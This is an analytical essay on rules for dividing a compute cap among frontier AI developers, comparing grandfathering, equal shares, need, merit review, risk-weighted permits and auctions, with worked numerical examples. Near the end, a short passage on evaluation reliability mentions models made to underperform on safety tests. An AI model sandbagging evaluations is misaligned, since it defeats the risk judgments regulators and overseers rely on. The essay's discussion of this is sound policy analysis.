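A rule can preserve existing relative shares without being based on the claim that past use creates a right. The simplest example is an equal percentage cut. Kamminga equates this with grandfathering, and developing countries rejected it as unfair in climate negotiations. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, most rich countries had to cut emissions to 92 percent of their 1990 level. Any two countries with that target had limits in the same ratio as their 1990 emissions. Some countries had different targets, such as 108 percent for Australia and 110 percent for Iceland, and poor countries had no limits.

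An equal limit on growth has a similar effect. If every developer may expand its compute by at most 20 percent a year, A can go from 50 units to 60 and D from 5 to 6. A still has ten times as much as D, and the gap has widened from 45 units to 54. D can catch up only if A grows more slowly than the rule allows. A newcomer with no compute could not add any, since 20 percent of zero is zero.

The AI Futures Project's proposal for US companies also uses percentages of each company's own compute. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and code of their safety research, with some exceptions, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. The safety minimum might start at about 5 percent and rise to 25 percent once the arrangement worked.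 As a stopgap, the government could raise the customer minimum to 100 percent, which would amount to a pause.

These requirements do work like grandfathering in the first year. If A, B, C and D hold 50, 30, 15 and 5 units, they may spend 2.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.25 units on improving their models. A shared cap of 5 units on that research, divided in proportion to past compute, would give them the same amounts. The two rules give different amounts once one company buys more chips than the others.

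The proposal would apply the same percentages to every company, but it may favour large companies more than grandfathering would. Suppose A has been spending 40 percent of its compute on making its models more capable, and D, a young company with few customers, has been spending 80 percent. A then uses 20 units for this work and D uses 4, a ratio of five to one. The 5 percent limit would raise the ratio to ten to one. D would also have to find outside customers for 3.5 of its 5 units, which is much easier for a company with an established business.

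The publication requirement has the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that safety research will improve capabilities by the same amount as another 5 percent of compute would. For the four developers together, that is 5 units. If all of them could make full use of everything the others published, A would have the equivalent of 7.5 units and D 5.25. D could not plausibly gain more than this from publication, since companies would duplicate some of each other's work and could withhold code that reveals how their models are built.

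The AI Futures Project also lists absolute limits as an alternative to percentages. A limit of 1.25 units of capabilities research per company would allow the same total of 5 units, and A would be allowed no more than D.

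## The case for equal shares

A flat limit of 1.25 units of capabilities research per company treats companies A and D as equals. A cap could instead treat countries or people as equals. Suppose a world cap covers ten developers, six of them American. Equal shares per developer would give American companies 60 percent of the cap. Equal shares per person would give the United States 4 percent, and equal shares per country would give it half a percent, as one of 193 countries.

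The argument for equal shares per person is about who owns a limited resource, while the argument for equal shares per country rests on the equal standing of states. Equal shares per developer are mostly a way to keep competition open.

### Equal shares per person

The moral argument comes from climate politics. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi objected to an American think tank's figures, which put India and China among the countries most responsible for global warming. They argued that the capacity of the oceans and the air to absorb part of what people emit belongs to everyone. They divided it among countries by population and blamed each country only for what it emitted beyond its share. They also distinguished the survival emissions of the poor, such as methane from a subsistence farmer's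 rice field, from the luxury emissions of the rich, such as exhaust from private cars.

The philosopher Peter Singer, in *One World* (2002), compares the atmosphere to a sink into which a whole village pours its waste. Nobody's use harms anyone else until the sink backs up. The villagers then have to limit what they pour, and those who have always poured the most can't point to any agreement that lets them continue. Nobody made the sink or has a better claim to it than anyone else, so Singer takes equal shares per person as the starting point. He also likes the rule because it is simple enough to work as a political compromise.

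Bovens tells nearly the same story about farmland but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks harmless use before the limit creates a claim that still holds after it. Singer thinks the early use was acceptable only because there was enough for everyone, so it creates no claim once there is not enough.

Like Bovens's argument, Singer's applies to the amount of frontier work the world will tolerate, not to the chips themselves. If a dangerous model could harm people everywhere, including people who never use AI, each permit lets its holder impose a small risk on all of them. It's hard to see why some of those people should have a larger claim than others to decide who gets the permit, or to be paid for it.

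Agarwal and Narain's point about survival doesn't apply to AI compute. Everyone has to cause some emissions to eat and keep warm, but nobody has to train a frontier model. The argument for equal shares therefore supports equal claims on the cap but doesn't require everyone to use the same amount of compute.

### Getting there gradually

Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, proposed moving from past shares to equal ones through a scheme he called contraction and convergence. Governments agree on a path for reducing total emissions to a safe level and a date by which every country's share of emissions will match its share of world population. Until then, each country gets the blend that Raupach and colleagues used, with the weight on population rising steadily from 0 to 1. Negotiators can bargain over the convergence date without reopening the question of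 how much the world can safely emit.

Suppose governments applied this to compute with a ten-year convergence. The United States would start at about 75 percent and lose 7.1 percentage points a year until it reached 4 percent, its share by population. If the cap stayed constant, the United States would still get 36 percent of all the compute allowed over the decade, nine times its share by population. The convergence date matters a great deal, and a decade covers several generations of AI models.

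The contraction half of the scheme may not suit AI, because governments might let a compute cap grow as safety methods improve. A growing cap would delay the cuts that convergence requires. If the cap started at 100 units and grew by 20 percent a year, American compute would rise from 75 units to about 98 in the fifth year, then fall to 78 in the eighth and 25 in the tenth. It would drop below its starting level only in the last two years, when the American government would have good reason to ask for a later deadline for convergence.

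### A slice of compute for everyone

The best-known proposal to share compute among individuals was an offhand remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI. On the All-In podcast in 2024, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. TechSpot reported that everyone would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a hypothetical future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider quoted him as saying, "You own, like, part of the productivity."

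Economists seem to have paid the idea little attention since. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals for sharing the gains from AI that can do all economically valuable work. It covers basic income, compute permits and taxes on everything from robots to land, but not universal basic compute.

Altman was talking about running time on a finished model. A share of a training cap would instead give each person a tiny say in which models get built. If a world cap allowed 10²⁸ FLOP of training a year, each of 8 billion people would get 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated speed, can do that much computation in a little over an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need the shares of 80 million people.

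People would therefore have to pool or sell their shares, and it matters what they keep when they do. Growiec and colleagues separate the ownership of capital, which includes compute, from the income it produces. In a two-person example, one person owns all the compute and earns 100 a year from it, while the other earns nothing. If the government taxes away half of that income and divides the revenue equally between them, they end up with 75 and 25. In the survey's model of a fully automated economy, the variance of incomes is proportional to the square of one minus the tax rate, so a 50 percent tax cuts it to a quarter. A 100 percent tax would make the two incomes equal. But at any tax rate, the first person still owns all the compute and, unless the law provides otherwise, decides how to use it.

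With its Citizen's Dividend, the AI Futures Project proposes selling compute permits and paying out the revenue. Growiec and colleagues think this would still leave the compute with a narrow group, while everyone shared the proceeds. They contrast it with universal basic capital, which gives each person a stake in the capital itself. They add that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate these stakes, or the policy would stop reducing inequality.

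People could use or sell the slice of compute Altman proposes. Using it for their own projects would give them a real right to compute, but if they sold it they would receive income and leave the buyer to decide how the compute is used. If people could sell all their future slices at once, those who needed cash would do so, and ownership would soon be concentrated again. A government could prevent this by letting people rent out only the current year's slice.

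It could also forbid sales and let people assign their shares to a developer of their choice. A company would then need 80 million supporters to do a 10²⁶ FLOP run. This would give the public some control over frontier AI, but companies that already have hundreds of millions of users would probably collect most of the shares.

### Why equalize compute in particular?

Simon Caney opposes grandfathering, but he doesn't accept equal shares per person either. In *Just Emissions* (2012), he argues that emissions shouldn't be divided separately from everything else people have. People want emissions only as a means to things like heating, transport and food, which some can get without burning much fuel. A fair division would consider each person's whole situation, so a poor person with no alternative to coal might deserve more than an equal share, and a rich person with plenty of solar power less.

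This objection seems even stronger for compute than for carbon. Hardly anyone wants compute for its own sake, and someone who wants help with their taxes or a diagnosis may be just as happy with a cheap AI service or cash as with a share of compute. The officials who divide a compute cap could take people's incomes into account when they allocate permits, so it is a weak defense of equal shares to say that these officials have no power to fix the distribution of everything else.

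A better reply is available if control of frontier compute gives people power over others. Democracies give every adult one vote regardless of wealth, because a vote protects people from being ruled by others and extra income can't replace that protection. If a few companies' training decisions will shape everyone's life, that is a reason to divide control of those decisions equally, whatever else people have. But supporters of this view would have to give up resale, since citizens aren't allowed to sell their votes. The argument also doesn't justify equalizing the compute behind a customer-service chatbot.

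### Equal shares per country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, wrote equal national shares into law by giving many countries the same allocation of AI chips. But it was a US export control, not a shared cap. The US government set the limits alone and put none on chips at home, and when one country bought fewer chips, the others couldn't buy more.

The rule sorted the world into three groups. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 key allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no restrictions on chip sales. China and other countries of concern could expect a refusal. Every other country got the same default allocation for 2025 to 2027, which the final text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set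 at 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 chip has 15,832 units, by an estimate quoted in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, so the allocation equalled about 50,000 H100s. It limited the total a country could accumulate from 2025 onwards. Officials would normally approve licences until the country reached that limit and refuse them afterwards.

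The allocation did not depend on population. India could have had one chip for every 29,000 of its roughly 1.45 billion people, Singapore one for every 120 people and Iceland one for every 8. If the three countries had divided their combined 150,000 chips by population, India would have got about 149,300, Singapore 620 and Iceland 40.

Neither result looks sensible. The government of a country with few people still needs some computing power for hospitals and public services, and the White House said the allocation would leave enough for such uses. This need is a good reason to guarantee every country a minimum, but not a good reason to give India and Iceland the same maximum.

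In practice, the shares would have been far from equal, because the rule had several exceptions. A government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security could have its allocation doubled. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips per buyer per year needed no licence and didn't count against the allocation. The largest exception would have let each company that met strict security standards hold up to 5,064 million units in a single country by 2027, or about 320,000 chips, more than six times the default for the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that such a company's chips would not count against the national allocation. A country with three approved companies could therefore have held about a million chips, compared with a default of 50,000 for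 a country with none.

Companies based in the United States or the 18 exempt places could also seek approval to put up to 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside that group, and up to 25 percent in all such countries together. Under this exception, companies that already had more chips could install more in those countries. A company with a million chips could have installed 70,000 in Brazil, while one with 100,000 could have installed only 7,000.

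The default allocation was also small for frontier training. Transformer estimated in January 2025 that developers had trained the leading models of the time on clusters equivalent to about 20,000 H100s and were training the next generation on about 100,000. A middle-tier country's whole allocation, for all its users until 2027, was half of one of these newer clusters. The White House said it wanted to keep frontier training in the United States. The equal shares applied only to countries that were behind, so they did not pose the threat that equal shares usually pose to whoever is ahead.

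The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the rule was never properly tested. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdensome requirements and harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded "to second-tier status". The second objection was about the line between allies and everyone else, and it would have applied equally if the middle group had received shares by population.

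A year later, the rule was still legally in effect, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A new regulation formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement requires licences for chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, and for data centres anywhere that provide more than a certain amount of remote computing to Chinese companies.

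### Equal shares per developer

Giving every developer an equal share requires no baseline of past use, so no developer gains from having been large or from exaggerating what it used. Equal shares would also be the quickest way to erase a lead in compute.

The trouble is that a company can become two companies much more easily than a country can become two countries. If one of n developers splits into m separate claimants, its owners receive

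cap × m ÷ (n + m − 1)

In the example with four developers and 60 units, splitting A in two raised its owners' total from 15 units to 24, and splitting it into five would raise it to 37.5. The others would have to respond. If all four split in two, each of the eight companies gets 7.5 units, so each group of owners is back to 15 but has extra legal costs. If D is too small to split, the owners of A, B and C get 17.1 units each and D gets 8.6. Splitting therefore favours the large companies that equal shares are supposed to hold back.

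The obvious remedy is to count all companies under common ownership as one developer. The AI Diffusion Rule did this for its small-order exception. In AGORA's copy of the rule, the yearly limit applies to the ultimate parent company, however many sellers or shipments are involved, so a buyer couldn't get a second allowance by setting up a subsidiary. But the rule also let a chip owner from an allied country count its chips against the limit of whichever company would operate them, so an owner with ten independent operators could have used ten limits.

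Partnerships would create the same difficulty for a compute cap. Amazon and Anthropic share the cluster at New Carlisle, and a test based on parent companies might treat them as two developers even when they work on one model. Regulators could instead look at who controls each training run, but they would then have to judge contracts and minority stakes one by one.

They would also have to decide who counts as a developer. If anyone can register, 56 shell companies could join the four real developers and reduce every share to one unit. Regulators could demand proof of serious work, such as a model trained with a certain amount of compute. That would keep out the shell companies but also genuine newcomers, and past scale would matter again because it would determine who qualifies for a share.

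Even honest claimants might end up with shares too small to be useful. Suppose a frontier training run takes 20 units. Under grandfathering, A has 30 units and can do one, but under equal shares each of the four developers has 15, so none can. With twenty developers, each would have 3. The number of companies that happened to qualify would determine the largest possible run.

How much is lost by dividing the cap depends on what a large run would achieve. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, prediction error is 1/xᵏ, where x is compute, so a developer with a quarter of the cap would have 4ᵏ times the error of a developer with all of it. If k were 0.05, the error would be only about 7 percent higher, although small differences in prediction error can accompany noticeable differences in ability. The four developers would also use much of their compute to teach separate models the same things.

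A government that wants to slow frontier AI development may want to block large runs, but equal shares wouldn't do this reliably, because two developers could merge, or one could buy another's permits or save its own for a second year. A ceiling on each run would block the 20-unit run in all of these cases.

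## The case for shares based on need, benefit or safety

Neither grandfathering nor equal shares depends on what developers do with their compute. Two companies that each used 15 units last year get the same number of permits under either rule, even if one reads hospital scans and the other makes joke videos. Need-based allocation would favour the first company. A government might also want to favour developers whose work benefits more people, or those that take more care over safety.

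### Necessities and luxuries

The philosopher Henry Shue made the best-known argument for putting need first in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), a response to proposals to cut emissions wherever cuts cost least. Shue objected that this treats all emissions alike, when some keep people alive and others are frivolous. Daniel Burkett, writing for the Prindle Institute, explains that Shue thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others could keep luxuries. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue recalls that he devised the distinction to stop schemes like cap-and-trade from pricing the very poor out of energy. A market in compute permits could have a similar effect, since an advertising company may well be able to outbid a public hospital.

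The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. Burkett points out that people need food, but someone who is already full doesn't need another helping. Duus-Otterström (2023), in *Subsistence Emissions and Climate Justice*, offers a stricter definition, under which emissions must serve a vital interest that could not reasonably be served with lower emissions. If the same test is applied to compute, a hospital's diagnostic service meets the first condition but fails the second if a much smaller model would work as well.

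Frontier training would rarely qualify for a share based on need, because a hospital that relies on an existing model can keep using it even if the developer trains no new ones. Need is therefore mainly a reason to protect the compute that runs models. Medical research might justify some training, but often of specialised models far below the frontier.

It is less clear that existing users count as needy. Some have reorganized their work around an AI service and would suffer if it disappeared, while others would hardly notice. A rule that counts every user as needy gives the largest share to the company with the most users, which repeats the argument from reliance.

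Safety research has a different kind of claim because it is meant to protect people who may never use the developer's products. Governments that cap compute because AI is dangerous also have a reason to make room for work that reduces the danger. But some safety research also makes models more capable, and every developer would have a reason to describe its ordinary research as safety work.

Need supports guaranteeing countries with little computing capacity a minimum amount of compute for essential services, but not enough for a frontier training run. The guarantee matters only if foreign suppliers might cut off a clinic, for example, or charge it more than it can pay.

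Regulators could meet vital needs first and grandfather the rest. The four developers in the earlier example used 50, 30, 15 and 5 units last year and now share a cap of 60. Suppose vital services took up 5 of A's units, 3 of B's, 6 of C's and 4 of D's. Regulators set aside those 18 units and divide the other 42 in proportion to each developer's other use last year. A gets 28.0 units, B 16.8, C 10.6 and D 4.5. Under plain grandfathering, D would get only 3 units and A would get 30. Priority for vital needs can therefore protect a small developer that serves hospitals without greatly reducing the largest developers' shares.

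The method fails if vital needs exceed the cap, and climate philosophers worry that subsistence emissions might exceed the carbon budget. It also doesn't guarantee that the extra permits go to vital uses. If D would have kept its hospital service running anyway, the extra 1.5 units free that much compute for something else.

Duus-Otterström argues that people may be allowed to produce subsistence emissions and still have to make up for them if they can afford to. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin to survive. The hiker does nothing wrong but should pay for the broken window. By the same reasoning, a profitable company that serves hospitals might deserve priority for the permits and still have to pay for them.

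### Awarding compute on merit

Public research programmes already divide scarce computing time according to need and merit. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot gives researchers and teachers access to chips, data and AI models owned by the government or companies.

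Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe how it works. A researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages that explains the scientific goal and shows how much compute the project needs. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month. They consider

- how well the project fits the programme's priorities, which include making AI more secure and easier to interpret
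- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon
- whether the technical approach is feasible
- whether the team needs the programme's resources
- the team's knowledge and experience
- whether the amount requested is justified.

A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines and may change the amount awarded. Applicants hear within three months. Those who succeed must use their award within a year and make their results public.

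Demand for this kind of computing time is high. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards time on some of the country's largest supercomputers, measured in node-hours (one hour on one of a machine's many linked computers). For 2026, it received 143 proposals asking for more than 141 million node-hours, according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre that runs the Frontier supercomputer. For 2024, it received 108 proposals asking for 103.5 million node-hours, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*, so the time requested grew by about 36 percent in two years. INCITE made 75 awards for 2024, or about seven for every ten proposals.

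Those figures don't show how much time was available. For one scheme at Australia's Pawsey supercomputing centre, requests were 1.6 times capacity for ordinary processors and 1.4 times capacity for the graphics processors that most AI work relies on, according to the centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. The four developers face a similar shortage, since they used 1.7 times as much compute last year as the cap now allows. Requests are a loose measure of need, though, because applicants who expect a cut may ask for more than they can use.

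Past scale can affect shares even when they are based on need or benefit. Dahan and colleagues warn applicants that proposals often fail because the team hasn't shown experience at a similar scale. It is sensible for reviewers to check this, but it favours teams that have already had a lot of compute. NAIRR addresses this with start-up awards, which let a team test its work on one system for up to three months and which reviewers approve in about two weeks. INCITE reserves 10 percent of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, much like a new-entrant reserve.

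The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) lets every researcher with an account use whatever computing capacity is free, with no guaranteed amount, and holds a competition for larger awards with higher priority. It sets a minimum size for these awards, partly to limit how many applications need peer review. Many groups use at least that much without an award. Under a compute cap, regulators could similarly give small developers a modest allowance automatically and review only large requests.

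These programmes show that panels can divide a limited supply of compute every year without a baseline of past use. But their task is much easier than dividing a shared cap would be. The largest group of H100-generation chips on Dahan and colleagues' list of NAIRR systems has 608 chips, while frontier developers were already training on the equivalent of about 100,000 in early 2025. NAIRR also gives away access to machines that it or its partners own, whereas a panel dividing a cap would be telling companies to leave their own machines idle.

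Choosing reviewers would also be harder. The people best able to judge a frontier training plan mostly work for frontier developers, so they would be deciding how much compute a direct competitor may use. In physics, a reviewer has little at stake in judging another physicist's proposal, and a rejected applicant can try again. Developers would also have to reveal their plans to the panel. NAIRR has a small version of this problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI are among its providers. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners.

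### Output as a measure of need

A formula would avoid the panel. Benchmark allocation, which Bornstein and Bedi prefer to equal shares, measures need by how much a company produces:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Carbon markets use this kind of formula for industries such as steel. Output is the number of tonnes of steel a company makes, and the benchmark is the carbon dioxide a reasonably efficient plant emits per tonne. A plant that emits less than the benchmark gets more allowances than it needs and can sell the rest, while a plant that emits more has to buy extra. The assistance factor is normally 1, but regulators can raise it to keep a company from moving abroad or lower it to punish past violations.

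In Bornstein and Bedi's version for AI, an allowance is a right to use a certain amount of electric power for running models. The benchmark is a standard amount of power per FLOP, and output is the number of FLOPs the company uses. They suggest that regulators could measure output over a period, and give the EU's two-year rolling average as an example. They exempt training because they fear a cap on it would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Their main aims are to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, so focusing on the compute that serves customers makes sense. A government worried about more capable models would mostly want to limit training.

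To see how many FLOPs a company can perform, divide its allowances by the power it actually uses per FLOP:

permitted FLOPs = past FLOPs × (benchmark ÷ company's own power per FLOP) × assistance factor

A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, may therefore use as much compute as it used before. If all four developers are equally efficient and have the same factor, A gets ten times as much as D, as it does under grandfathering.

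Efficiency changes the shares only slightly. Suppose D needs 20 percent less power per FLOP than the benchmark and the other three match it. D's figure rises by a quarter, from 5 units to 6.25. If regulators then scale everyone down to fit the cap of 60, A gets 29.6 units, B 17.8, C 8.9 and D 3.7, compared with 30, 18, 9 and 3 under plain grandfathering. To match A's share, D would have to use a tenth of the benchmark power per FLOP or have an assistance factor ten times as high.

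Output in this formula is therefore mostly a measure of past scale. The comparison with steel fails because customers want steel itself, whereas a FLOP is only a step towards the answer they want. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The formula rewards a company for using less power per FLOP, but if the company found a way to answer the same queries with half as many FLOPs, its measured output would halve and, once regulators updated its average, so would its allowances. It would lose allowances for the kind of efficiency that the scheme is supposed to encourage.

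Regulators could count answers instead. The company in the last example would then keep all its allowances and could sell half of them. But a one-line reply and a day of programming would both count as one answer unless regulators weighted them, and companies could inflate their totals by splitting long answers into short ones. The count would still depend largely on how many users a company already had.

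Unlike a fixed baseline, a rolling average lets a developer grow into a larger share. If D uses 5 units one year and then buys enough allowances to use 10 the next, its two-year average rises to 7.5, so its free allocation goes up by half. With a fixed baseline, it would have to buy the same extra allowances every year. But under a rolling average, using more compute now earns a larger allocation later, so developers have a reason to waste compute.

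Nor does the formula guarantee a shared cap. Bornstein and Bedi would leave output uncapped, so if it rose by half while the benchmark fell by 10 percent, total allowances would rise by 35 percent. They expect a falling benchmark to reduce the number of FLOPs used. If companies' chips improve as quickly as the benchmark, however, the formula permits just as many FLOPs as before, using less electricity. (Their proof that companies would use less compute depends on the price of allowances rather than on this formula.)

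The assistance factor could bring need back into the formula. Regulators might set it at 1.5 for a company that mainly serves hospitals and at 0.8 for one that abuses its market power. Bornstein and Bedi list such abuse as a possible reason for a reduction. But someone would have to choose those numbers for each company, so the formula would no longer avoid the panel.

### Permits weighted by risk

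A government that caps compute for the sake of safety might care less about who needs it than about who can be trusted with it. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published in February 2026, proposes a market that takes this into account. Joel Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies the economics of AI governance. Under his proposal, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, based on compute thresholds and signs of capability, and caps the total compute for those runs. Developers obtain tradable permits for it, but the number of permits they need per unit depends on how risky independent evaluators judge them to be:

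permitted compute = permits ÷ risk multiplier

A developer with 30 permits may use 20 units of compute if its multiplier is 1.5, or 40 if its multiplier is 0.75. It could double its compute by improving its security and safeguards enough to lower its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75. Christoph thinks this would turn safety from a public-relations claim into a cost that companies can reduce.

Regulators who use a risk multiplier still need a rule for allocating the permits. Christoph refers to auctions, whose revenue could pay for evaluators and auditors in poorer countries, but regulators could combine risk weighting with any of the other rules. Suppose they grandfather the permits, so that A, B, C and D get 30, 18, 9 and 3. If A's multiplier is 1.5 and the others' is 0.75, the four may use 20, 24, 12 and 4 units of compute. B overtakes A, and because A's multiplier is twice D's, A's allowance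 falls from ten times D's to five times.

Those amounts add up to 60, but other ratings would give a different total. If every developer had a multiplier of 0.75, the same 60 permits would allow 80 units of compute, and if every developer had 1.5, they would allow only 40. The scheme caps risk-weighted compute rather than total compute. A government may want this, as long as the ratings are right. If evaluators became more lenient over the years, developers could use more compute with the same number of permits.

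The arithmetic also depends on risk doubling when a developer's compute doubles, but large training runs may be dangerous in ways that small ones are not. If risk grew with the square of compute, the careful developer with 40 units would pose twice as much risk as the careless one with 20, despite having half the multiplier. A ceiling on the size of each run would help limit the added risk from large runs.

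Evaluators can test a model only after the developer has used its permits, so the multiplier would have to depend on the developer's earlier models, its security and its plans. A newcomer has no earlier models to test. If regulators gave it a multiplier of 1.5 as a precaution, each of its permits would cover half as much compute as those of an incumbent with a multiplier of 0.75. The rule is meant to reward safety, but it would then also protect the companies with the longest record from competition.

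*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests a more detailed way to score risk, though for a system of safety buffers rather than permits. It multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how widely it reaches into other systems. The reach factor has a minimum for highly capable models, so isolating one doesn't reduce its score to zero. This is a good way to capture risks that compute alone misses, but it would need changing before regulators used it for a cap. The autonomy factor is relative to the most autonomous system so far. When a more autonomous system appears, the scores of all the others fall, and their developers would need fewer permits even though those systems are no safer than before.

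### Can anyone judge?

Every rule in this section depends on a judgment that developers would try to influence. Companies can exaggerate the value of a vital service or a research proposal, and they can hide dangers when Christoph's multiplier is set. A company with 30 permits would gain 20 units, a third of the whole cap, if its multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.75.

Safety tests are not yet reliable enough to set developers' shares. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough as an open question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that evaluations can't detect kinds of failure nobody has thought of, so it would use them to adjust a compute threshold but not to replace it. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could catch developers that make their models underperform on the tests, but *Flexible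 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls preventing such underperformance a very difficult open problem.

A rule that ignores risk is still not neutral. A cap that requires every developer to hold one permit per unit of compute in effect gives them all a risk multiplier of 1, which is surely wrong for some of them. Training compute is only a rough guide to risk, and the California report points out that it doesn't account for how companies distribute a model or how people use it.

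Christoph replies that bank regulators face the same difficulties. Banks have to fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Under the international Basel rules, the amount depends on risk weights. A $100 loan with a weight of 50 percent counts as $50, so the bank needs half as much shareholders' money for it as for a $100 loan with a weight of 100 percent. Banks try to get low weights, and regulators try to stop them from cheating. Christoph concludes that accounting for risk imperfectly is still better than not accounting for it at all. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* likewise describes the Basel weights as estimates that have proved useful.

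Neither offers evidence that the weights work well, and the record of risk weights in banking is mixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held large amounts of mortgage securities with excellent ratings and low risk weights, and then lost heavily on them. Bank regulators can compare the weights with actual losses because borrowers default every year. Calibrating a multiplier for AI in the same way would require a record of many catastrophes, which doesn't exist.

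The banking example is still useful, because of what regulators did after the crisis. They kept the risk weights but added a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital relative to a bank's total exposure, whatever the weights. A compute cap could have the same kind of backstop. Regulators would fix total compute at 60 units and let the ratings affect only how the developers divide it:

share = cap × (developer's permits ÷ its multiplier) ÷ (the sum of permits ÷ multiplier for all developers)

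If evaluators rated every developer 0.75, the developers would get 30, 18, 9 and 3 units, the same as without ratings. The total would stay at 60, so lenient evaluators could no longer loosen the cap. They could still favour one developer over another. Each developer would lose compute whenever a rival's rating improved, so it would have a reason to check its rivals' safety claims as well as to inflate its own.

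## The case for selling the permits

If the regulator auctions the permits to the highest bidders, it doesn't have to judge whose work is most urgent or most careful. A company can still exaggerate the value of its work, but it has to pay for the permits it wins.

Suppose the regulator auctions the 60 units under the cap, and a newcomer, E, joins the four developers. Every winning bidder pays the lowest successful bid, here 10 per unit. The bids below are invented.

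| Developer | Bids | Units won | Payment | Units under grandfathering |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 25 units at 12, 25 more at 6 | 25 | 250 | 30 |
| B | 10 units at 12, 20 more at 6 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| C | 10 units at 12, 5 more at 6 | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| D | 10 units at 11 | 10 | 100 | 3 |
| E | 5 units at 10 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

If the regulator sells the permits, it doesn't need a baseline of past use. D doubles last year's use because it values the extra units more than A values a 26th unit. E, which has no record of past use, buys on the same terms as everyone else, and a developer that held back last year loses nothing by having done so.

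The auction also raises 600 for the public. Under grandfathering the permits would be just as scarce, but developers would get them free, and half would go to A. The permits are valuable only because the government limited the supply, so it's hard to see why A's shareholders have a better claim to that money than the people the cap is meant to protect. A's best reply is the argument from reliance, since it would have to pay 250 to run half the equipment it already owns.

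If units are sold one at a time, a developer that needs 20 for a training run might win only 15 and have paid for something it may not be able to use. Combinatorial auctions, which let bidders make offers for whole packages, would solve this. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a plan to sell time on existing chips this way, so that customers who need an uninterrupted stretch could bid for one and others could accept scattered hours. The same method should work for permits.

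Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds that regulators rarely use tradable rights outside pollution and natural resources, with isolated exceptions such as taxi licences and airport landing slots.

### The permit scheme in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes a plan to sell compute permits. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. The scenario's authors put the chance that it happens at between 3 and 15 percent, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

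In the scenario, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. (Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, give the limit as one doubling a year.) Once countries have negotiated national caps, companies bid for permits to build robots or compute, and can then trade those permits freely. The scheme mostly leaves consumer electronics alone. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would consider permits for consumer hardware only if production was on track to reach about twice its current level.

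For 2032, the scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The Citizen's Dividend pays out most of the permit revenue to American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaching about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars.

The figures for 2032 are consistent with each other. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the first dividend would cost about $12 trillion, or two-fifths of the country's GDP in 2025. If the number of robots quadrupled to 80 million that year, companies would need 60 million new permits, which at $200,000 each would also bring in $12 trillion. But in the scenario, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, compared with the usual 3 percent or so. Hamamoto notes that the authors are uncertain about their economic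 model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. That may be true of the plan as a whole, but permits would sell for far less than $200,000 if robots were less profitable.

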